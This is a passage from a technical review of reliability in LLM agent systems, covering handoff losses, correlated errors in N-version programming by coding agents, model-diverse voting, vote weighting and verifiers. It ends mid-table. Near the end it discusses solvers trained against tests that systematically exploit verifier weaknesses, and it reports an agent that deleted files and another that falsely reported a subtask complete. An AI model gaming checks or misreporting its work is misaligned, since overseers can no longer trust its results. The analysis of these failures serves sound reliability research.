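Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, include this loss in the compounding formula. If each handoff reduces the chance of success by a factor of e⁻ʰ, which is a loss of about h when h is small, then a chain of n steps with a handoff after each can't succeed more often than

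e⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ʰ

however reliable the votes are. Even a loss of one in a million per handoff limits a million-step chain to 37%. MAKER could pass this limit only because it handed over the complete position.

Their model also gives the best block length when handoffs lose information and no voting takes place. Suppose that each step already in an agent's context raises the error rate of the next one by a. In a block of m steps, the growing context then costs about am/2 per step on average, and the handoff costs h/m per step. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

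m = √(2h/a)

If handoffs lose nothing, single steps are best. The more a handoff loses, the longer each agent should keep working.

Anchan and Sen tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on ledgers of up to 100 transactions. They compared one agent that handled the whole ledger with a series of agents that each handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in the previous agent's note. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71% with more than 36,000. On 20-transaction ledgers, the final balance was right 64% of the time with the series and 49% with the single agent. On 100-transaction ledgers, it was right 10% of the time with the series and never with the single agent.

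Splitting therefore helped even without voting and with notes replacing the full record. But the required contents of each note were known exactly: the balance, the open holds, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. Anchan and Sen estimated the loss per handoff at about 3.5%, though the uncertainty range includes zero. If that estimate is right, the 19 handoffs in a 100-transaction ledger would limit success to about 50%, even if no agent made errors on its own transactions. The formula gives a best block length of 4.8 transactions, close to the five Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand.

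Open-ended research rarely comes with such a list of what to write down. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses records of research agents in use to estimate the probability that one finding survives one summary. When a web search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57.1% of the time, which the paper takes as its estimate. The figure is only a stand-in, because it was measured between a search and the same agent's next turn, and a result that the agent had no use for also counts as lost.

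A finding is also less likely to survive when it competes with others. In He's model, an agent that receives b findings keeps each with probability

C b⁻ᵟ

where C is 0.571 and δ, estimated from how often agents ever used a source, is about 0.34. One might expect smaller contexts to solve the problem of crowding. But suppose that ten agents each summarise ten findings, and a lead agent summarises their ten reports. Each finding then has to survive two summaries, with a probability of C² × 10⁻²ᵟ, or C² × 100⁻ᵟ. The crowding loss is the same as if one agent had read all 100, and the second summary adds another factor of C. By this formula, a single agent would keep about 12 of the 100 findings and the two-level team about 7.

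The lead agent also has to write a brief explaining each task to the agent that will do it. From 1,012 annotated runs of five multi-agent systems, He estimated that about one brief in sixteen goes off target. This lowers the share of findings that a two-level team keeps, relative to a single agent, from 57% to 54%. The estimate depends mostly on one of the five systems. It probably overstates the loss, because runs that go wrong tend to produce more briefs and an agent that misunderstands its brief may still return something useful.

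In He's model, splitting the task means the lead agent reads ten reports instead of 100 findings, so fewer errors can enter the one context that lasts for the whole task. Shorter contexts also cost less, and in the model, a two-level team delivers more than a single agent for the same money when a task has more than about 400 findings.

An intermediate number of agents did best in a small test on value-added tax. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same five decisions about each sale among different numbers of agents and ran 40 cases five times each. A single agent was right 72% of the time, two intermediate set-ups 83%, and five agents with one decision each 77%. The intermediate set-ups' lead over five agents was too small to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. With five agents, 39 of the 46 failures arose at the last decision,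 which depends on all the others. When Santos inserted one false but plausible record, the set-ups with the most agents lost the most accuracy.

Dividing a task can also leave an agent unable to detect that something has gone wrong. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of long, repetitive computer tasks, found that splitting the work into subtasks was by itself counterproductive. In one run, an agent deleted receipts it had misclassified as incorrect, couldn't find the files again and reported failure. The next agent took over the damaged state, misread its instruction as a request to upload a receipt, and reported its subtask as complete.

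### Why a vote can't restore missing information

Suppose that a step needs a finding that reaches the agent with probability q. Every vote on the step uses the same note. If the finding is missing from it, all the votes are guesses, so even unlimited votes succeed with a probability of at most

q + (1 − q)g

where g is the chance that the most common guess is right. With q at 0.571 and no realistic chance of guessing, voting can't raise the success rate above 57%. The votes may be independent given the note, but they share the gap in it, much as samples from one model share a mistaken belief.

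Agents in a team don't make up for one another's omissions if each works on a different part of the task. If a research agent leaves a finding out of its report, no other report contains it. In von Neumann's circuits, by contrast, several components carry copies of the same signal.

Checks between related pieces of work can recover some but not all missing information. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, analyse this with the theory of error-correcting codes. They assume, optimistically, that messages between agents may go missing but are never wrong. If a check shows that two claims are either both true or both false, an agent that knows one can work out the other, but the check doesn't help if both are missing. Some groups of claims depend on each other in this way and stay unresolved however many rounds of messages the agents exchange.

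Redundancy can help if it comes earlier, while the original material is still available. Suppose three agents each summarise the same material, and each summary has a 57.1% chance of including a given finding. If the agents omit findings independently and the next agent receives all three summaries, the finding reaches it 92% of the time. A majority vote on which findings to keep would raise the chance only from 57.1% to 61%, because it discards anything that appears in just one summary. If the model omits a finding because it consistently judges it unimportant, neither method will recover it. Three summaries also give the next agent more to read, and He's data suggest that agents use a smaller share of their findings as those findings accumulate.

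## Making the copies fail differently

If copies of one model make the same mistakes, an obvious remedy is to use copies that differ. Supporters of N-version programming had the same idea, and hoped that teams who wrote their programs separately would make unrelated mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which checks fifteen geometric conditions on a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more and counted a test as a failure if any of the program's 241 results differed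 from a reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests. Programs written in different states also shared failures. One from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 tests, when independent errors would have produced about two.

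About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the students had to use a comparison function with limited precision, and borderline cases gave different results. Other students tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

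A shared mistake doesn't always defeat a vote. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. The forgotten angle caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests. So how often a shared mistake causes joint failures depends on the rest of the code.

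Knight and Leveson suggest two reasons why so many faults were shared. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so the remaining faults are mostly shared.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and asked each to write one program. Forty-eight of the configurations produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, 12 produced no program to test, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave wrong results.

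| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number if independent | about 126 | 115 |

The ratio of 429 to 115 understates how closely the failures matched, because the worst program fails so often that it would fail alongside others by chance. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, we would expect about three joint failures, but Ron and colleagues found 419.

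Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may also contain them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is very large, while a circle just wide enough to span the two outer points contains all three.

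The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where each program had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. The choice of agent system mattered more with OpenAI's Codex, since none of its eleven accepted programs failed.

### Which failures the vote removed

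Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for triples. The worst triple failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

The published totals are consistent with 18 programs sharing a fault that shows up on the same 419 inputs, and two others failing together on another ten. A triple fails on the 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18 programs. There are 816 triples with three of them and 4,590 with exactly two, which together make up 31% of all triples. Multiplying this share by 419 gives an average of 130.96 failures per triple. The pair with ten shared failures adds 0.03, for a total of 130.99, which matches the average Ron and colleagues report.

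A triple of programs removes the shared fault either completely or not at all. The average program failed 387 times. About 230 of those failures were shared with no other program, and about 157 were shared with at least one. Voting removed all of the unshared failures but only a sixth of the shared ones. More than half of all failures came from the worst program, which the other two members of a triple nearly always outvoted.

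Larger groups would do better here because only 18 of the 48 programs have the fault, so most programs still answer each of the 419 hard inputs correctly. With five programs per group, 27% of groups would still contain a majority with the fault, but a vote among all 48 would remove the error. If 25 programs had the fault, larger groups would make the error more likely, and a vote among all 48 would always produce it.

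The improvement also looks smaller when compared with the best single programs. A triple chosen at random had a 68% chance of never failing, but 56% of single programs never failed either, and anyone who could identify one of those 27 programs would not need a vote. The acceptance tests were too short to identify them, because a program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

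### How different methods could beat independence

Under Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two programs from the same population fail together at least as often as independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found that two programs developed by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

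Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the argument. Each method has its own difficulty function. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a program written with method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for method B. The programs fail independently on any given input, so over all inputs

P(both wrong) = ē_A ē_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where ē_A and ē_B are the average error rates. The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which can't be negative.

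Suppose the inputs fall into three equal groups, and each of three methods fails on 30% of a different group and nowhere else. Each method is then wrong 10% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but here no two methods fail on the same input, so the majority is always right.

Even without a negative covariance, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. But it can still do worse than two programs from the better method. If A is wrong on 1% of every kind of input and B on 10%, a mixed pair fails together ten times as often as two programs from A.

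The formula also describes a system that works whenever either program does, such as an agent with a perfect verifier. Majority votes are harder to optimise. Every simple rule Littlewood and Miller found for dividing methods among three voters depended on conditions nobody can check in practice.

### Different models, languages and prompts

The theory leaves open whether any available methods differ enough in which problems are hard for them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using twelve models, five programming languages and three prompt styles on 224 programming problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. They discarded about 41% of the programs for failing three basic tests.

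For each pair of remaining programs that failed at least one further test, the correlation score was the number of shared failures minus the number expected under independence, divided by the standard deviation. A score of zero means independence, and a negative score means the pair shared fewer failures than independence predicts. The average was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Even the least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.80. No pair of models showed the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

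The score treats all tests for a problem as equally hard, so part of the excess comes from tests that are hard for everyone. That part is still harmful, because variation in difficulty weakens a vote.

Pato Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the actual improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if errors were independent. The table gives the results for three programs.

| What the three programs have in common or vary | Same for all three | At least two different |
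|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most. But five votes did not deliver a larger share than three, and they raised a program's average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. The best pair of models was less reliable (0.97) than GPT-OSS alone (0.98).

Programs that look different can still fail together. C++ programs from different models had a similarity score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for programs from the same model, but programs from different models still had correlated failures. When Pato Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs, they often found one cause behind several patterns of failure. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. This variety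 still helps a vote somewhat, because programs that share a misconception do less harm when they fail on different inputs.

The twelve models did not include the strongest ones available in 2026. The stronger models among the twelve failed less like the others, so combining different models that are equally strong might work better. However, repeated samples from the same stronger model still failed together.

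### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a question can shift the probabilities of the model's answers without changing its knowledge. If the agent spreads many votes evenly over several wordings, the answer with the highest average probability wins. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model is wrong 90% of the time with one wording but 20% of the time with each of two others. The average error rate is 43%, so a large vote across all three wordings picks the right answer, while a large vote with only the first wording would pick the wrong one. Rewording can also make a vote fail. If the model is wrong 10% of the time with the original wording and 80% of the time with each of two new ones, the average error rate is 57%, so the vote across all three picks the wrong answer.

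Pato Nogueira and colleagues used three prompts: one for a plain solution, one for step-by-step reasoning and one for an unconventional approach. Programs written with different prompts were almost exactly as correlated as programs written with the same prompt; the scores differed by only 0.03. Asking for unconventional solutions lowered the share of fully correct programs from 40.0% to 37.8%. The problem description was the same in all three prompts, so the study doesn't show what rewording it would do.

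Data diversity, an older technique in which identical programs receive slightly different inputs, comes closer to that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes experiments with it. Ammann and Knight took the programs from the 1986 experiment and, whenever one failed, ran it again on a slightly altered input. Depending on the fault, the second run failed between 0% and 99% of the time. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of the same software on machines that were not in exactly the same state, and the system survived 82% of failures caused by software.

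Rewording should therefore work best on errors that depend on how a step is presented. In the Towers of Hanoi run, the model misread the order of the disks in a list, and listing them in the opposite order might avoid that mistake. If a model wrongly treats the circumcircle as always the smallest enclosing circle, it will probably do so however the prompt is worded.

### When a weaker model lowers accuracy

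Li and Hai found that models from different families usually share fewer errors than models from the same family. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues measured latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. For models that are wrong 17% of the time, the formula gives an error floor of about 14% at a correlation of 0.75 and 8% at 0.45. But this comparison assumes all the models are equally accurate, and the best model from another family is often weaker.

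When there are two possible answers, adding models B and C to a stronger model A changes the result only if B and C agree with each other against A. The vote is then more accurate than A alone only if

P(A wrong, B and C right) > P(A right, B and C wrong)

This holds whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent and B and C have the same accuracy q, while A has accuracy p, the condition becomes

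(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

If model A is 90% accurate and the models' errors are independent, a majority vote with two equally accurate models, B and C, beats A alone only when B and C are each more than 75% accurate. If they are each 60% accurate, the vote is right only 79% of the time. Correlated errors change this threshold, and a model below 75% can still help if it is often right when A is wrong.

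Weaker models do less harm to a vote when there are more possible answers, because their wrong votes are spread across more options. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) simulated four models with independent errors and accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A plain vote was right 85.1% of the time with two possible answers, about five points below the best model, and 95.5% of the time with ten.

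Ai and colleagues also tested real models. They started with one strong model from each of four families, then added a weaker model from each. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the plain vote's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.2%. The added models were less accurate and came from families already in the vote.

### Choosing models that complement each other

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best group of a given size would contain the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can add more to the group than a more accurate one. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information about the right answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. It estimates this from questions with known answers. It also uses those questions to make the final decision,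 choosing the answer that was usually right when the chosen models gave the same combination of votes.

In a test with twelve models and 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical questions, a group of five models chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a group of the five most accurate models. Most of the five most accurate models came from OpenAI, while in one typical run the better group also included models from three other developers. The gain is modest, since the best single model was wrong about 17% of the time.

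Favouring disagreement too strongly when choosing models did worse than ignoring it. A standard method that rewards accuracy but penalises similar answers levelled off at about 17.3%. In the same run, its second and third choices were only 66% and 67% accurate. The penalty is misleading because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that are each right on 95% of two-choice questions must agree on at least 90% of them, however different their errors are.

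Larger groups also need more data. Twelve models can give 4,096 combinations of votes, and Turkmen and colleagues had fewer than 6,700 statements to learn what each combination meant. On MMLU, their error rate fell to 14.1% with six models but rose to about 17% with all thirteen. Part of that rise comes from combinations that were rare or missing in the data, so a poor result from a large group doesn't prove the extra models were useless.

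### Weighting the votes

Another way to use a weaker model is to give its vote less weight. Ai and colleagues derive the best weights for models whose errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Suppose there are K possible answers. A model with accuracy x gives the right one with probability x and each wrong one with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1). Its vote therefore multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against any other by x(K − 1)/(1 − x). Independent evidence multiplies, so the logarithms add up, and the weight of each vote should be

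w = ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x))

Ai and colleagues call this rule Optimal Weight. When there are two possible answers, a model with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and a model with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker models to outvote the stronger one. A model that guesses at random has a weight of zero. If all the votes have the same accuracy, the rule reduces to an ordinary vote, so it is no better than ordinary voting for repeated samples from one model.

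The accuracies usually have to come from questions with known answers, but models' agreement with one another also contains information about them. With two answers and independent errors, models i and j agree with a probability that satisfies

2P(agree) − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1)

Three models give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. For example, if the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. One version of Ai and colleagues' method searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the observed pattern of agreement.

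Shared errors can make this method badly wrong. Suppose that one model is right 90% of the time, and two others are each right 70% of the time and always agree with each other. The good model agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 66% for the good model and 100% for the other two.

Inverse Surprising Popularity, Ai and colleagues' other rule, doesn't require estimates of accuracy. For each vote, it calculates how the other models usually answer when that model gives a different answer, and subtracts these expected votes from the actual count. With two possible answers, this is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each model's weight is 1 plus the average of 2P(agree) − 1 over the other models. The weight is between 1 and 2 if the model agrees with the others more often than chance. The rule gives more weight to models that agree more with the others.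 Agreement is a good sign of accuracy when errors are independent, but a poor one when models share mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on judging which of two responses is better (UltraFeedback), on MMLU, and on predicting which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers (ARMMAN). The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the weighted votes, they estimated accuracies by treating the answers chosen by Inverse Surprising Popularity as correct.

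| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four strong models | 73.1 | 91.0 | 85.3 |
| Plain vote, four models | 72.2 | 89.3 | 85.2 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity, four models | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Optimal Weight, four models | 73.7 | 90.4 | 85.8 |
| Plain vote, all eight models | 70.2 | 87.2 | 84.4 |
| Optimal Weight, all eight models | 72.4 | 88.6 | 84.9 |

Weighting beat the plain vote on all three datasets and beat the best single model on two of them. It helped most on MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, but even there Optimal Weight answered only 24.8% correctly, compared with 17.2% for the plain vote.

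Optimal Weight did worse with eight models than with four on every dataset. If its probabilities had been correct, adding models could never have made the best rule less accurate, because the rule could have ignored them. The eight included two models from each family, so shared errors within families probably distorted the weights. Someone with enough questions whose answers are known can measure each model's accuracy directly, and may find that using the best one alone is simpler and just as good.

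### What every copy shares

All these methods change who answers or how the answers count, but every copy still works from the same specification. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to weaknesses in that specification. This seems right for two of the fifteen conditions, both of which involve angles. The specification leaves open whether to compare the inside or outside angle formed by three points, and with limited precision the two comparisons can give different results. Programs from one Gemini model used the outside angle and were marked wrong because the reference program used the inside angle.

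The circumcircle mistake is different because the question of whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. A better model could avoid it, and 30 of the 48 programs did. But being better at geometry would not help a model work out which angle the writer of an ambiguous specification meant. If most models prefer the same reading and the writer meant the other, adding more models makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

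If models interpret an ambiguous passage differently, their disagreement can reveal the ambiguity. Ron and colleagues also propose using correlated faults to find unclear passages. Asking the specification's writer is more direct. In the 1986 experiment, students could send in questions, and when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to everyone.

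Keeping the teams that write each version apart can make errors in the requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 because this would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against such errors. Airbus did use separately written versions on several of its aircraft.

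A wrong input needs a different remedy, because programs that correctly process the same faulty reading will all reach the same wrong result. Engineers address this with functional diversity, in which subsystems use different inputs and principles. For example, an aircraft may estimate its altitude with instruments based on different physical effects. An agent that needs a company's revenue could take one figure from the annual report and another from a regulator's database. Comparing the two could reveal a typo that models reading only one source would all repeat.

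## Checking answers and sampling again

A vote returns the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer to a step 30% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 70%, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. But if the agent can check each answer individually, for example by running a program on known inputs, it can reject the wrong answer however often it appears, and the right answer only has to appear once and pass the check.

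### The cost with a perfect verifier

Suppose first that the verifier never makes a mistake. The agent samples an answer, checks it, and samples again if the verifier rejects it. Each attempt is right with probability 1 − e, so if the attempts are independent, a step takes 1/(1 − e) attempts on average. If a check costs c times as much as a model call, a chain of n steps costs

n(1 + c)/(1 − e)

on average. Zhao and colleagues point out that this cost, unlike the cost of voting, has no logarithmic factor. A perfect check leaves no error, so a step costs the same in a chain of a thousand steps as in a chain of a million.

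In their experiments, a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra used 0.87 times as many tokens as solving the step. With a perfect check of this length, a model with 90% accuracy would need the equivalent of about 2.1 solving calls per step. First-to-ahead-by-k voting needs about 6 for a 1,000-step chain and 10 for a million-step chain. In the example with 30% accuracy, where voting can't succeed, checking would take the equivalent of about 6.2 calls per step.

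The average number of attempts grows without limit as e approaches one. A step that the model gets right once in 1,000 samples takes 1,000 attempts on average, and on a step that it never gets right, the agent would keep sampling forever. A perfect verifier leaves the agent with no answer rather than a wrong one, which is usually less harmful because the agent can stop and ask for help.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

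Let f be the probability that a check accepts a wrong answer, and u the probability that it accepts a right one. The agent runs t checks on each answer and uses the answer only if all of them accept. If the checks err independently, an attempt produces a right answer that passes with probability (1 − e)uᵗ and a wrong answer that passes with probability efᵗ. In all other cases the agent tries again. The odds that the accepted answer is wrong are therefore

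e/(1 − e) × (f/u)ᵗ

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by f/u, so a check helps only if it accepts wrong answers less often than right ones. Aksu uses Bayes' rule to derive the same law for the odds that an answer is right.

If a model is wrong on 5% of steps, the odds of an error are 1 to 19. If each check accepts 10% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, passing a check divides those odds by 9.5. After one check, 0.55% of accepted answers are wrong, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds only 0.4% of the time. After three checks, 0.006% are wrong, and the chain succeeds 94% of the time.

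With three checks, a step takes an average of 1.2 answers and 3.7 checks, which cost about as much as 4.4 calls at the price measured for GPT-6 Astra. First-to-ahead-by-4 voting costs the same at 95% accuracy, and with independent votes it would complete the chain 99% of the time. Imperfect checks may therefore be no better than votes on steps that a model usually gets right. Checks are more useful when the right answer is in the minority, or when a check costs far less than an answer, as running a test often does.

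Aksu's example favours checks more strongly. A solver is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five checks bring the error rate below 0.1% and take about 33 calls, including retries. Aksu compares this with about 1,400 votes, based on a conservative bound for a fixed-size vote. First-to-ahead-by-k would need about 350, so checking reduces the number of calls by a factor of about ten rather than forty.

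When checks are imperfect, the number needed per answer also grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. A million-step chain needs six checks per answer, while the 1,000-step chain needed three. A right answer has to pass every check, so more checks mean more false rejections. At a 5% false rejection rate the effect is small, and the longer chain needs 1.4 answers per step. But if each check rejected half of all right answers, a 90% chance of success would take about 17 answers per step for 1,000 steps and about 540 for a million. Zhao and colleagues prove that in such cases the number of calls per step grows as a power of the chain's length.

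### Errors that pass every check

All these results assume that the checks err independently. Suppose instead that 2% of wrong answers pass every check, while the others pass each check about 8.2% of the time. A single check still accepts 10% of wrong answers, so testing each check separately would not reveal the difference. Zhao and colleagues calculate the result by replacing fᵗ with the probability that a wrong answer passes all t checks. For three checks, that probability rises from 0.1% to 2.05%, and the chain's chance of success falls from 94% to 28%.

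| Checks per answer | Success over 1,000 steps, independent checks | Success if 2% of wrong answers pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 56% | 21% |
| 3 | 94% | 28% |
| 4 | 99% | 27% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 17% |

The error floor returns because deceptive answers pass the verifier. About 5% of samples are wrong and 2% of those are deceptive, or one sample in 1,000, which is enough to put about one undetectable error into each chain. Using more than three checks makes the result worse. The extra checks reject more right answers but still pass the deceptive ones, which become a larger share of what the agent accepts.

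Language models that judge answers do share errors of this kind. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, passed at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote of those judges would therefore accept at least a third of the wrong answers. Even if the vote accepted every right answer, it would multiply the odds that an accepted answer is right by at most three, compared with 9.5 for one check in the example above.

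Taking a majority vote among more judges can even lower the quality of the accepted answers. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of right answers, 70% of deceptive wrong answers and 5% of other wrong answers, and 30% of wrong answers are deceptive. One judge then accepts 24.5% of all wrong answers, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3.7. A majority of very many judges accepts every right answer and every deceptive one, so its approval multiplies the odds by only 3.3. Iyengar proves that quality falls whenever extra judges raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

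Aksu gives a more general limit. If all of an agent's checks use the same evidence, the result can't be more reliable than the best possible decision from that evidence, however many checks the agent runs. A second judge who reads the same solution may add very little. Running the program or looking up the disputed figure adds evidence that the first judge didn't have.

### Retrying selects for the verifier's mistakes

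The rate of accepted errors can be much higher on hard steps than on average. Suppose a check has the same error rates as before, but the model gets the step right only 1% of the time. Each attempt then has a 0.95% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 9.9% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, so about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. The agent will nearly always get an answer through the check, after about nine attempts on average, but that answer will usually contain an error of the kind the check can't detect.

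In a chain, one such step limits the chance of success to 9%, even if every other step is perfect. With three independent checks, only 10% of the answers accepted at this step would be wrong. But if 2% of wrong answers pass every check, 70% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

If a is the probability that an attempt is right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, then the chance of having accepted a right answer within N attempts is

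(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar uses this formula to show that the success rate levels off at a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. More attempts only raise the chance that the agent accepts an answer.

On any single step, an answer accepted on the hundredth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. When steps vary in difficulty, answers accepted later are more likely to be wrong, because the easy steps are already finished. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on 90% of steps and 1% of the time on the other 10%. With one check and one attempt per step, 1.7% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 9.6% with unlimited attempts.

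Repeated rejection is therefore also a sign that a step is hard. In the same example, the check rejects four attempts in a row on about 1 in 14,000 easy steps and 63% of hard ones. An agent that stopped after four rejections would avoid most of the errors on hard steps, but would interrupt a chain of 1,000 easy steps about 7% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described the problem in an early paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, with its original tests as the verifier. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

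The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that was accepted. When a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even though attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts. For some models the score declined much more gradually, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

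They also found that weaker models had more errors among their accepted programs. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. The hidden tests may overstate the problem somewhat, since many tasks don't specify how a program should treat unusual inputs, so a defensible choice could count as an error.

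Later work supports the ceiling and adds to the explanation. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem. As the number of attempts rose from three to ten, the improvement from retrying came closer to the gain the ceiling predicts. Iyengar repeated the comparison of models on three sets of programming tasks and found that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests.

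That is consistent with the result for weaker models, because one rate is a share of wrong programs and the other is a share of accepted programs. A verifier catches a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, but the stronger model makes fewer of them. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. About 19% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

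The best balance between more answers and more checks therefore depends on the task. Iyengar used a small set of problems with known answers to choose the balance, and came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### When the solver aims at the check

A solver that retries finds a verifier's weaknesses by chance. A solver can also exploit them systematically, for instance if its developers trained it with a reward for passing the tests. Aksu describes this as a game in which the verifier is fixed and the solver chooses the answers most likely to pass. The relevant false acceptance rate is then the highest rate for any wrong answer. If wrong answers can pass as often as right ones, the check adds nothing, however well it catches ordinary mistakes.

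By this standard, almost every set of program tests fails. The tests are fixed, so a wrong program that passes once will always pass, and a solver that has found one can submit it every time. This worst case is too pessimistic as a forecast for ordinary use, because real solvers may not find such a program. But it explains why a false acceptance rate measured on one model's mistakes, when it wasn't exploiting the tests, may not hold after further training against the same tests. Aksu names proof checkers and type systems as exceptions, because what they accept doesn't depend on how the solver found its answer.

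### Verifiers ranked by what they share with the solver

The more a verifier has in common with the solver, the more likely it is to accept the solver's errors. The table starts with the verifier that has the least in common with the solver.

| Verifier | What it shares with the solver | An error that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
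| Program tests | The specification, and the solver's misconceptions if the solver wrote the tests | A program that fails only on untested inputs |
| Tool, such as a calculator or database | The query that the solver chose | A correct result for the wrong query |
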